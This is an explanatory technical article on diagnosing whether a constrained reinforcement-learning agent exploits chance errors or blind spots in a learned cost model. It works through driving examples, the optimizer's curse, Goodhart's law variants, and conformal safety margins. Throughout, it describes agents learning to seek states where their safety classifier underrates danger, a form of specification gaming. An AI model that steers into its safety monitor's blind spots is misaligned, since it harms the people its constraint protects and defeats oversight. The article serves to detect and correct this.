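# Diagnosing whether a constrained agent exploits noise or blind spots in its cost model

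## What is a learned cost model, and in which two ways can it mislead an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to collect more reward. A self-driving car might earn reward for reaching its destination quickly, but that reward doesn't discourage it from cutting in front of a lorry. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which measures unsafe behaviour, and the agent must keep its total cost under a limit.

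For many tasks, nobody can write the cost as a formula. Engineers instead collect examples of behaviour, ask people to label them safe or unsafe, and train a cost model, or cost classifier, to predict how unsafe a new state, action or trajectory is. The agent then trains against these predictions. If they are too low in some situation, the agent can keep its predicted cost within the limit and still act dangerously.

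An agent's true cost can exceed the limit while its predicted cost stays below it for two reasons. The first is chance error. Every trained model has some, and an agent looking for fast routes will tend to settle on routes whose cost the model happened to underestimate. The second is a blind spot, where the agent has reached a kind of situation that any similarly trained model would get wrong. Telling the two apart takes some work because both produce the same symptom.

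### The constrained decision process

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, calls the de facto standard for safe reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward $R(s,a)$ and a cost $C(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later steps count for less, and a limit $d$. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected sum of discounted rewards under the policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected sum of discounted costs. The agent's task is

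$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

The benchmark tasks in *TraCeS* by Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and 0 to each safe step, and they set a total cost limit of 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The formula applies the limit to the average cost over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes exceed it.

Many algorithms handle the limit by penalising cost. They maximise $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ when cost is above $d$ and lowering it (never below zero) when cost is below $d$. With a learned cost model, the algorithm applies this rule to predicted cost. An underestimate then reduces the penalty for the dangerous manoeuvre, and it also lowers $\lambda$, which weakens the penalty on all cost, because the agent appears to be under the limit.

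### From labels to predicted cost

Engineers learn the cost when it is too hard to write by hand, as in driving. Travel time is easy to define as a reward, but a formula for the cost would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and the behaviour of every other vehicle in the scene (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024, *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*). Whether a manoeuvre is a violation also depends on context. In an example from Low and colleagues, leaving the lane to avoid a pothole may be fine at low speed, but the same deviation at high speed on a clear road is a violation.

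The system that Chirra and colleagues built alternates between collecting labels and improving the policy. The current policy drives for a while. An evaluator watches selected trajectories, cut into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if it contains an unsafe state anywhere. Every state in the segment inherits that label, and a neural network learns to predict the labels. For a state-action pair that occurs with frequency $n_g$ in safe segments and $n_b$ in unsafe ones, the best-fitting estimate of the probability that it is safe is

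$$p = \frac{n_g}{n_g + n_b} ,$$

and the model assigns a cost of 1 where $p$ falls below one half and 0 elsewhere. A standard constrained algorithm updates the policy with these costs, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the harmless act of keeping to the middle lane appeared in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones, because the car often did something reckless shortly afterwards. Then $p$ is 0.375, and the model wrongly assigns it a cost. The model cannot make the opposite error with an unsafe state, because every segment that contains one is labelled "unsafe", so its $p$ is 0. Chirra and colleagues conclude that the learned cost can only overestimate the true cost, so a policy that keeps predicted cost within the limit also keeps true cost within it.

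The proof does not settle the matter because it assumes that every state occurs in the feedback. Chirra and colleagues describe the model as prone to errors on novel states, and the policy keeps reaching new ones as it changes. In practice, dangerous underestimates arise from states without labels, wrong labels, inputs that leave something out, or a network that fits its data imperfectly. These underestimates matter far more than false alarms. *Trial without Error* (2017), an early experiment on Atari games, trained a network to imitate a human overseer who blocked catastrophic moves, with the goal that it never misclassify a catastrophe.

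### The cost model and the cost critic

Constrained agents usually also learn a cost critic, which is easy to confuse with the cost model. The cost model rates the current step, such as a lane change, while the critic estimates the total discounted future cost if the agent continues with its current policy. In the system of Low and colleagues, one network turns accept-or-reject labels on trajectories into a cost for each step, and a separate critic trains on the resulting sequence of costs.

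A critic can be wrong even when every per-step cost is right. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave agents the true cost of each step and compared the critics' estimates with the discounted cost averaged over 1,000 episodes. With two established algorithms, the critics consistently underestimated this cost during training in several environments. Gao and colleagues attribute this to minimisation. Even if the random errors in the estimates average zero, the smallest of several estimates tends to be below the true smallest value. This is an instance of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of an option chosen for its good estimate to turn out worse than estimated.

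So a diagnosis of the cost model has to leave out the critic. Predicted cost is the output of the driver classifier, the cost model that drives the agent's training, summed over the steps of actual episodes. True cost comes from a trusted label, simulator or human judge, and the cost gap is true cost minus predicted cost. A violation without a positive cost gap has a cause other than the cost model. Agents can break constraints even without a learned cost model. In one of the tasks of Chirra and colleagues, where a robot has to stay within set bounds, the best agent trained on the true cost function still broke the constraint on 0.4 per cent of steps, against an average of 1.9 per cent for agents with a learned cost.

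### Noise and blind spots

In each of two situations, the self-driving car does something with a true cost of 1. In the first, it cuts into a short gap in front of a lorry. The labelled drives happened to include few such manoeuvres, so the network learned a slightly wrong boundary between safe and unsafe gaps and misses this one. If engineers collect a fresh set of drives in the same way and retrain the network, the boundary will move, and the new model will probably flag this gap and miss some other one. Noise is error that would differ in a cost model retrained on a fresh sample of data.

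In the second situation, an ambulance approaches and the car keeps its speed. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator that covers turning and stopping but contains no emergency vehicles. An agent trained there cannot distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, and more training in the simulator will not change this. The paper is about what an agent can perceive, but the same reasoning applies to cost models. If a cost model's inputs do not record ambulances, it will rate the scene as ordinary traffic, and so will every retrained version of it. This is a blind spot, a region where error recurs across retrained models because their data, features or labels share a defect.

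The distinction can be put in symbols. Let $c$ be the true cost of a state, $\hat{c}$ the driver classifier's prediction, and $\bar{c}$ the average prediction over many retrainings. Then

$$c - \hat{c} = (c - \bar{c}) + (\bar{c} - \hat{c}) .$$

The first term on the right is the shared error, and the second is noise specific to this model. Suppose the driver classifier predicts 0.10 for the short gap, and four retrained models predict 0.80, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.85. The average of all five, 0.67, is a rough estimate of $\bar{c}$, and it splits the cost gap of 0.90 into 0.33 of shared error and 0.57 of noise. If the five predictions for the ambulance are 0.03, 0.05, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, almost the whole cost gap is shared error. Most real errors are probably a mixture of the two, as in the lorry case.

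Shared errors may well be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard dataset, two language models that both got a question wrong agreed on the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across different architectures and companies. Language models answering test questions are very different from cost models, so the figure does not apply directly, but the finding makes it risky to assume that separately trained models err independently.

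"Noise" here means only that another model trained in the same way would make errors in different places. A trained classifier is a fixed function, so it returns 0.10 every time it is given the same gap in front of the same lorry, and its errors don't average out over repeated visits as static in a sensor reading would. The estimator of Low and colleagues does include a random draw at each step, but the trajectory and the network's weights determine the distribution from which it draws, so its average prediction is also fixed. An agent can therefore learn where chance errors lie, just as it can with blind spots.

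### Where the error comes from, and how the agent got there

Discussions of exploitation often merge two questions, whether the error is idiosyncratic or shared and whether the agent reached it through passive selection or directed search. Either kind of error can be reached in either way. In passive selection, options are drawn without regard to the model's errors, and at most one choice, based on reward and predicted cost, favours options whose cost the model underestimates. In directed search, repeated feedback steers the agent towards such options.

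| | Error peculiar to the driver classifier | Error that retrained models share |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive arrival** | An engineer samples 100 overtaking plans and keeps the fastest one with an acceptable predicted cost. It contains a cut-in that this classifier underrated by chance. | A randomly sampled drive happens to meet an ambulance, and the car does not give way. |
| **Directed search** | Over thousands of updates the car learns to produce the exact gap and speed at which this classifier's prediction dips. | The car learns to tuck in behind ambulances, because traffic parts for them and predicted cost stays low. |

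An agent engages in targeted exploitation when it learns to produce the conditions under which its cost model errs, whether or not other models share the error. This is easy to overlook when the agent exploits one model's chance errors, because a retrained classifier would flag the manoeuvre and the violation can look like bad luck. The agent has nonetheless learned to repeat the manoeuvre, and has every incentive to keep doing so while it trains against the same classifier. The random drive past an ambulance is not targeted exploitation, even though all the retrained classifiers miss the danger, because the agent has not learned to seek it out.

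Bossens describes the steering mechanism in a related problem. He trains an adversary that may distort a simulated world only within a set distance of the original. He warns that an adversary scored on the states it visits may learn to visit states where the distance is small instead of reducing it everywhere. His remedy is to score the adversary on fresh random states. Bossens raises the problem as a possibility, and it doesn't involve errors in a learned cost model because the algorithm computes the distance directly. The incentive still applies to a constrained agent, since it also has some control over the states that make up its score.

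If the agent's own inputs also omit ambulances, it cannot direct its search into that blind spot unless some other cue is correlated with them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that such cues exist. For example, an agent without a feature for emergency vehicles may still register a vehicle's size or colour. They use this correlation to predict where blind spots lie, and a reward-seeking agent could use it to reach them.

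### What each diagnosis calls for

Noise is fairly easy to reduce. Averaging several cost models trained on separate samples cancels much of the error specific to each one, and training on more labelled drives of the same kind reduces it further. A more cautious variant adds a safety margin. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) proposes this for agents that learn from recorded data, using an ensemble of cost critics and judging safety by their mean estimate plus a multiple of the spread among them. The margin reduces the set of permitted policies. The same method could work for cost models.

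The samples should be separate. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that disagreement within an ensemble of networks reflects the randomness of the training procedure. Networks trained on a single dataset can still learn the same chance patterns from it. Averaging the models produces a fixed function, so an agent can search for its remaining errors.

None of this corrects a blind spot. If five models all score the ambulance scene near 0.04, their average will also be near 0.04. Their agreement doesn't show that the score is right, either. In a synthetic example in *Position* (2025), an ensemble had low estimated uncertainty even though its predictions were systematically biased. An engineer who mistakes a blind spot for noise will pay for more data and still have the blind spot. The opposite mistake wastes money on new sensors or annotators when a few extra models would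 have been enough.

The remedy for a blind spot depends on its cause. If the training data lacked certain states, the evaluator has to see them. Chirra and colleagues send the evaluator trajectories with enough states absent from earlier feedback. In their comparison, about 1,950 queries chosen this way did better than 2,000 chosen at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. This method fails when the model's inputs omit the ambulance, because the state then counts as familiar. In that case, the model needs a new feature.

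Sometimes the labels cause the error. Every retrained model will keep rating the harmless middle lane from the earlier example as unsafe as long as the evaluator labels whole segments of the same sort of driving. The models share this error too, but it makes them too cautious. Chirra and colleagues expect more data to reduce such errors, but they can guarantee that the errors disappear only when the evaluator labels single steps.

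When nobody knows which feature is missing, Ramakrishnan and colleagues rely on an overseer who sees the real situation and judges whether the agent's actions are acceptable. One "unacceptable" verdict is enough to reveal a blind spot. The overseer can't rule one out by approving the agent's actions, however many times, because the next road that looks the same to the agent may have an ambulance on it.

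## How much violation would noise alone produce?

Chance errors alone can push a constrained agent over its cost limit, and fairly simple statistics can estimate how far. An engineer needs that estimate first, because only a violation that chance can't explain is evidence of a blind spot. The null hypothesis is that the cost model has no shared error, meaning that $\bar{c}$, its average prediction over many retrainings, equals the true cost $c$ of every policy, and the driver classifier's prediction $\hat{c}$ is off only by noise. All costs below are averages per episode.

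### The lowest of several estimates

The optimizer's curse can arise even when estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, trace it to the choice itself, because an option is more likely to be chosen when an error makes it look better than it is. For costs, these errors are underestimates. For example, a builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated what the job will cost.

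The proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it for values, and it carries over to costs with the signs reversed. Let $s$ be the policy with the lowest predicted cost and $b$ the policy with the lowest true cost. By definition $\hat{c}_s \le \hat{c}_b$. The predictions are unbiased, so $\hat{c}_b$ averages $c_b$ over retrainings, and therefore

$$E[\hat{c}_s] \le E[\hat{c}_b] = c_b .$$

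If noise can change which policy has the lowest prediction, then the lowest prediction is, on average, below the lowest true cost, $c_b$. Otherwise the two are equal on average. The chosen policy's true cost $c_s$ can't be less than $c_b$, so its expected cost gap, $E[c_s - \hat{c}_s]$, is zero or positive. This argument doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent of one another.

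The size of the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. Ben-Haim reprints an example from Smith and Winkler in which all options have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normal errors. With three options, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten options by 1.54. With thirty, the excess is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. So if a cost model has errors of this kind with a standard deviation of 5, its lowest prediction among ten equally dangerous policies will be about 7.7 too low on average.

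Real differences between the options weaken the curse because noise is then less likely to determine which one is chosen, but they weaken it less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation that had put the expected disappointment at 0.22 standard deviations, instead of 0.54, for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart.

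Correlated errors also reduce the bias from choosing the route with the lower predicted cost. Suppose two routes both have a true cost of 30, and the model is equally likely to predict 25 or 35 for each. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one prediction is 25, so the lower prediction averages 27.5. If the model always errs in the same direction on both routes, the lower prediction averages 30 and the choice adds no bias. The correlation here is between one model's errors on different routes, not between different models' errors on the same route.

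### An agent at its limit

A constrained agent maximizes reward within a cost limit, so its predicted cost usually settles near that limit. A car that never overtakes has a very low predicted cost, but it arrives late. Taking a minimum can therefore explain why cost critics underestimate, but it poorly describes how the agent uses its cost model. The curse still applies, however. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) considers a decision-maker who wants the best outcome within a treatment budget, and it identifies the same weakness in any rule that simply compares estimated cost with the budget.

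What matters for the agent is the average true cost of the policies whose predicted cost equals the limit. Suppose that across the policies the agent might adopt, true cost is normally distributed with mean $m$. The prediction is $\hat{c} = c + e$, where the error $e$ is also normal, averages zero and is independent of $c$. The variance of the predictions is then $\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(e)$, and their covariance with true cost is just $\mathrm{Var}(c)$, because the error contributes nothing to it. When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance. For a predicted cost of $c'$, this gives

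$$E[c \mid \hat{c} = c'] = m + k\,(c' - m), \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(e)} .$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the same formula for reward models, which predict how highly people will rate a language model's answers. They also show that the formula holds approximately for errors that are not normally distributed but stay within a narrow range.

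The number $k$ is the share of the variation in predictions that reflects real differences between policies. If the model is perfect, $k$ is 1 and the best guess is the prediction itself. If the predictions are mostly noise, $k$ is close to 0 and the best guess is close to $m$ whatever the model predicts. This is regression to the mean, in which a policy selected for its extreme prediction usually has a true value closer to the average.

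Even unbiased predictions need correcting. Unbiasedness means that policies with a true cost of 25 receive predictions that average 25, but an engineer who sees a prediction of 25 has to infer the true cost from it. If the average policy costs 40, policies that truly cost 30 are much more common than policies that truly cost 20, so a prediction of 25 is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate.

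Take some invented but reasonable numbers. True cost has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the error has a standard deviation of 5, and the limit is 25. Then $k = 100/(100+25) = 0.8$, and the expected true cost of a policy predicted at 25 is

$$40 + 0.8 \times (25 - 40) = 28 .$$

Although the cost model is unbiased and its errors are half the size of the real differences between policies, policies predicted to cost exactly the limit exceed it by 3 on average. Their true costs have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times (1 - 0.8)} \approx 4.5$, so about three in four break the constraint. The average excess is $(1-k)(m - c')$, which grows as the limit is lowered, from 0 at a limit of 40 to 6 at a limit of 10.

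### Reward finds the underestimates

The agent picks the policy with the most reward among those with a predicted cost of 25, rather than an arbitrary one as assumed so far. This increases the violation.

Since $\hat{c} = c + e$, every policy with a predicted cost of 25 has an error of $e = 25 - c$. Among these policies, the more dangerous a policy is, the more the model has underestimated its cost. Even if a reward for speed is unrelated to the classifier's errors across all policies, choosing the fastest policy with a predicted cost of 25 favors large underestimates, because fast driving tends to be dangerous. This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about the classifier.

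Suppose reward and true cost have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ among policies predicted at 25, and the agent picks the most rewarding of $n$ independent candidates. Write $z_n$ for the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.51 for $n = 100$. If reward is normally distributed too, the expected true cost of the winner is

$$28 + \rho \times 4.47 \times z_n = 28 + 0.5 \times 4.47 \times 2.51 \approx 33.6 .$$

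| Candidates predicted at 25 | Expected true cost of the most rewarding one | Expected cost gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 31.4 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 35.2 | 10.2 |

With 100 candidates, roughly 98 per cent of the winners would break the constraint. Noise alone produces, on average, a predicted cost of 25 and a true cost of 34, though an engineer who saw those figures might well suspect that the agent had found a blind spot in the classifier.

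The example somewhat overstates how much violation noise alone would produce. If reward depends on true cost and not on the classifier's errors, a correlation of 0.5 at a fixed prediction requires a correlation of about 0.79 across all policies. With a correlation of 0.5 across all policies, the best of 100 would cost about 30.8. Training a real agent also changes its policy in small steps, and a classifier tends to make similar errors on similar policies, so 10,000 updates amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent draws.

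If noise is the whole problem, Smith and Winkler recommend the standard correction, which is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of the options by Bayes' rule. For normal distributions, this gives the formula above. To get an average true cost of 25, the engineer would lower the limit on predicted cost to 21.25, or to about 14 if the agent picks the most rewarding of 100 candidates. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* considers a margin proportional to the uncertainty in the cost, but objects that the multiplier is not in units anyone can reason about. Its preferred rule fixes the probability of violation that the decision-maker will tolerate. In the example, a tolerance of 5 per cent would lower the limit on predicted cost to about 12, before accounting for selection by reward, and would exclude nearly all the policies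 the agent might adopt.

### Two predictions that can fail

The noise account would be of little use if it could accommodate any result. It makes two predictions that an engineer can check.

Because $k$ is positive, a policy with a lower predicted cost also has a lower expected true cost. If the engineer tightens the limit from 25 to 20, the expected true cost at the limit drops from 28 to 24. The cost gap grows from 3 to 4, but the agent still becomes safer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton apply this reasoning to reward models. If noise of this kind were the only problem, true reward would always rise with predicted reward, but in their experiments it eventually fell.

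This prediction is easy to misapply to a constrained agent, because noise alone can raise true cost while predicted cost stays constant. In the table above, it raises true cost from 28 to 35.2 at a predicted cost of 25. Such a rise is therefore evidence against noise only if it is larger than the formula allows. Clearer evidence against noise is a rise in true cost when predicted cost falls and the amount of search stays the same.

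The null hypothesis also predicts what happens when the winner is scored again. Suppose the engineer scores the winner among 100 candidates with a replica classifier, trained separately for the same task. The replica's error had no influence on the choice, so its score should average 33.6, the expected true cost, while the driver classifier will still give 25. A single replica's error has a standard deviation of 5, so one score of 29 would prove little. Averaging four independent replicas reduces that standard deviation to 2.5, which is usually enough to reveal a gap of 8.6. If the replicas also average 25 and the true cost is 34, noise peculiar to the driver classifier doesn't explain the gap.

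Statisticians use the same idea to judge the winners of experiments. In cross-fitting, they choose the winner on one part of the data and estimate its value on another. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), this performs best when the treatments are similar. That is encouraging for cost models, since an agent near the end of training often chooses between policies that differ very little. However, the replicas can't also be used to choose the policy. If the engineer tries many policies and keeps the one with the best replica scores, those scores are subject to the winner's curse too.

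### When the assumptions fail

The formula needs values for $m$ and the two variances. An engineer can estimate them by sampling policies without regard to predicted cost and measuring their true costs in a simulator. But the estimates depend on which policies are sampled, and the policies an agent considers late in training may be nothing like those it began with. Ben-Haim raises this difficulty about the Bayesian correction in general, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. If the mean $m$ were 60 instead of 40, the expected true cost at a prediction of 25 would be 32 instead of 28, so the baseline is best treated as a range.

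The cost model may already make part of the correction. A model that predicts average costs well pulls its extreme predictions towards the mean, so among policies like those in its training data, a prediction of 25 corresponds to an average true cost of 25. Choosing at random among these policies therefore leaves no average gap between predicted and true cost. Selecting by reward still raises the true cost, because policies with the same prediction differ in true cost. With the same leftover spread, the most rewarding of 100 such policies would have a true cost of about 30.6.

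Errors may be larger for some policies than for others. Suppose one policy has a predicted cost of 25 with an error of 5, and another has a predicted cost of 22 with an error of 15 because the training data contained little driving of that kind. The formula gives 28 for the first policy and 34.5 for the second. The policy with the lower predicted cost is therefore more dangerous, and uneven noise alone can cause this reversal, even without a blind spot.

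The shape of the error distribution matters most for the first prediction. If the error is independent of true cost and the logarithm of its probability density curves downwards everywhere, true cost is certain to rise with predicted cost, whatever the distribution of true costs. The normal distribution meets the density condition, but heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large errors are not especially rare, do not. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that for some of these, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

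Rare large errors can make expected true cost rise as predicted cost falls in the worked example. Suppose the classifier underestimates the cost of one policy in a hundred by an additional 30, and that each retraining changes which policies are affected, so that the error is still noise. As predicted cost falls from 25 to about 12, expected true cost falls from 28 to 22, but it rises back to 25 at a prediction of 5. Truly safe policies are so rare at that level that more than half of the policies predicted there have the large error. So a reversal alone doesn't prove a blind spot. Replica classifiers would show that the error is noise in this case, because few of them would make the same large error on the same policy.

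### Four forms of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this. In its basic model, a regulator permits only states whose score on some measure passes a threshold. Reversing the sign of the score turns this rule into a limit on predicted cost.

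The mechanism described so far is regressional Goodhart. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects on the difference between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, since no measure is exact, but it is also the mildest form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to overcome, because Bayes' rule is enough.

Regressional Goodhart can include blind spots as well as noise, because Manheim and Garrabrant's definition doesn't mention retraining. Suppose no cost model for the car receives any information about ice. A policy that happens to favour icy roads has a higher true cost than predicted, one that avoids them has a lower true cost, and these errors average zero across all policies. Optimising for reward can select for these errors just as it selects for noise, and true cost may well keep rising and falling with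 predicted cost. But the error is a blind spot because every replica has it. In this case only the test with replica classifiers can detect the problem.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the learned relationship was too simple. A cost model trained on slow traffic might treat danger as proportional to speed, which is roughly right at 50 kilometres an hour but badly wrong at 150. In other cases the system or the measuring instrument starts to behave differently. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. Retrained models would usually share such errors, so most extremal cases are blind spots. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect that this form mainly caused the eventual fall in true reward in their experiments. *Embedded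 Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional form because the change can be sharp.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure, or on something connected with it, breaks the measure's link to the goal. In ordinary traffic, drivers brake hard when something has gone wrong, so a cost model may learn to associate hard braking with danger. An agent can then lower its predicted cost by not braking. Any replica trained on similar drives would probably make the same mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect causal Goodhart to look much like the regressional form in experiments such as theirs, so a plot of true against predicted cost might not reveal it.

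In the adversarial form, the agent's goals differ from the regulator's. In one version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect, the regulator adds the measure to the agent's own goal as an incentive, and the agent's efforts then make regressional errors worse or lead to extremal ones. (The name comes from a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.) This version closely fits constrained reinforcement learning, where a penalty on predicted cost is such an incentive.

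The two papers define the adversarial form differently. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reserve it for a policy that actively manipulates its measure, which they thought their models were too weak to do. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires only that the agent have a goal of its own and optimise enough, so the car that picks the fastest of 100 plans predicted at 25 could count as an adversarial case even though every error it benefits from is noise.

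## Why does good accuracy on held-out data not settle the matter?

Engineers usually judge a cost model on held-out data, which are labelled examples they set aside before training. Held-out accuracy measures how often the model is right on steps drawn at random from recorded drives, but a trained agent chooses where it goes and can encounter the model's errors far more often. Suppose a model rates 99.9 per cent of held-out driving steps correctly, and its only errors are short gaps in front of lorries, which make up one in 1,000 steps and which it rates as safe. If an agent spends 40 of the 1,000 steps in an episode in such gaps, its predicted cost is 0 and its true cost is 40, against a limit of 25.

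Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The trained model influences which inputs come next, while each input's correct label stays the same. Their main example is protein design, where an algorithm proposes new sequences that the model rates highly. The model's error on its training data may be a poor guide to its error on those sequences.

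### A safety margin from held-out errors

An engineer might add a safety margin to predicted cost and use the held-out errors to decide its size. Split conformal prediction is a standard way to do this, and it comes with a guarantee. The engineer computes the cost gap for each of $m$ held-out examples, sorts the gaps from smallest to largest, and takes as the margin $\hat q$ the gap in position

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1) \rceil ,$$

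where $\alpha$ is the share of misses the engineer will tolerate. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is the 90th smallest gap. If a new example comes from the same source, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged list, so there is a 90 per cent chance that the margin covers it. The agent must then keep predicted cost plus $\hat q$ under the limit.

This works for any model and any distribution of errors, but only if the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning it could equally well have been one of them. A state that an agent has sought out doesn't meet this condition.

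*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters in optimisation with learned constraints, where a solver finds the best decision that a learned model accepts as feasible. The study involves no reinforcement learning, so its results carry over to constrained agents only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because the solver also pursues an objective up to a limit set by a learned model.

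### Exact coverage with any violation rate

Thind and colleagues prove that the guarantee does not bound how often the solver's decisions are unsafe. In their counterexample, a decision is a point $(u,v)$ with both coordinates between 0 and 1, where $v$ can represent speed and $u$ closeness to a lorry. The decision is safe if $u + v - 1 \le 0$, but the learned constraint leaves out $u$ and requires only $v - 1 \le 0$, so the model's error is $u$. If points are drawn uniformly from the square, a margin with 90 per cent coverage is about 0.9. Adding this margin changes the learned constraint to $v \le 0.1$.

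The solver minimises $\beta u - v$, where $\beta$ varies from one problem to the next. Every problem rewards speed, so the solver always sets $v = 0.1$. If $\beta$ is positive, it chooses $u = 0$ and the decision is safe. If $\beta$ is negative, it chooses $u = 1$, so $u + v - 1 = 0.1$, which is a violation. The violation rate is therefore the share of problems with a negative $\beta$, which can be anything from 0 to 1, while coverage of random points is exact in every case.

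Requiring 99 per cent coverage doesn't help much. It lowers the speed limit to about 0.01, which shrinks each violation to 0.01, but the same problems still end in a violation. The result also doesn't require a model that always underestimates danger. When Thind and colleagues replace the learned constraint with the best least-squares fit, $v - \tfrac12$, whose errors average zero, the violation rate can still take any value.

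### Why reweighting doesn't rescue the guarantee

If the agent enters short gaps three times as often as the recorded drivers did, it seems natural to count each held-out short gap three times. This weight is a likelihood ratio, the probability of an input under the new behaviour divided by its probability in the data. Fannjiang and colleagues extend this idea to feedback covariate shift and prove that it restores the guarantee. The method suits protein design because engineers often draw new sequences from a distribution they specified, so they can compute the ratio exactly.

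Their proof requires the data to give some probability to every region where the new inputs can fall. Thind and colleagues show that this condition fails when the learned constraint is active, meaning the solver's decision lies exactly on the limit. In the square, every decision lies on the line $v = 1 - \hat q$. A random point has zero probability of landing on that line, so there are no held-out examples there to reweight, and the ratio would require dividing by zero. The method fails even if only some decisions lie on the limit. In one of their experiments, 64 per cent of decisions lay on the limit on one benchmark and 70 per cent on another.

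Constrained agents also tend to settle near their limit, but many sample their actions from a distribution, so the ratio can exist. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old one known to be safe. The method caps the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities and loosens the cap only as far as data from the safe policy justify. In one test, a language model proposed sequences for a synthetic biomolecular design task. The share of infeasible sequences soon passed 80 per cent without the cap, but the researchers could use the cap to hold it near a chosen level.

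Long episodes make this harder because the ratios for each action multiply together. If a new policy makes each of 1,000 actions 1 per cent more likely, the ratio for the whole episode is about 21,000. A few old episodes would then dominate the estimate.

### From 90 per cent coverage to 17

Thind and colleagues tested the conformal margin on three simulated engineering problems, in which the learned constraint represented a minimum output or water pressure. They set the margin to cover 90 per cent of random inputs, and it covered between 88.9 and 94.0 per cent of fresh ones, but it made almost no difference to the solver's decisions.

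| Benchmark | Violations without a margin | Violations with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

A second experiment measured coverage directly in 30 runs on the first two benchmarks. The margin covered at least 89.5 per cent of random inputs in every run, but for the decisions the solver returned, coverage was below 90 per cent in 26 runs and 17 per cent in the worst run.

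Closeness to the limit explains only part of the loss in coverage, and the rest comes from which points near the limit the solver selects. The solver's decisions tend to lie near the limit, where the model might be inaccurate, so Thind and colleagues compared them with random points that lay equally close to it. In almost every run where they found such points, the margin covered more of them than of the solver's decisions, by between 12 and 70 percentage points. Coverage also recovered, to 100 per cent in 28 of the 30 runs, when they added a strong penalty that pulled the solver's decisions towards a known safe point.

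On the methane reactor, a larger margin, meant to cover 99 per cent of random inputs rather than 90 per cent, covered all the decisions returned with one type of model but made the objective 20 to 26 per cent worse. With a neural network, coverage still fell 3 to 23 points short.

### An assumption that removes the problem

Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in an earlier paper, *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025). They also build a conformal margin into an optimisation problem, and they prove that a decision the system accepts is truly feasible with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether a point is truly feasible, learning that the system accepted it does not change the probability that the conformal interval contains the true value.

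This assumption is strong for a solver that tends to choose points whose cost is underestimated, and for unsafe points it leads to a contradiction. The system accepts a point only if the whole interval lies within the permitted range. If an accepted point is unsafe, its true value lies outside that range, so the interval must have missed it. Coverage among accepted unsafe points is therefore always zero, but the assumption implies that it is at least 90 per cent when $\alpha = 0.1$. Both can be true only if the system never accepts an unsafe point, which is a stronger result than the theorem was meant to establish.

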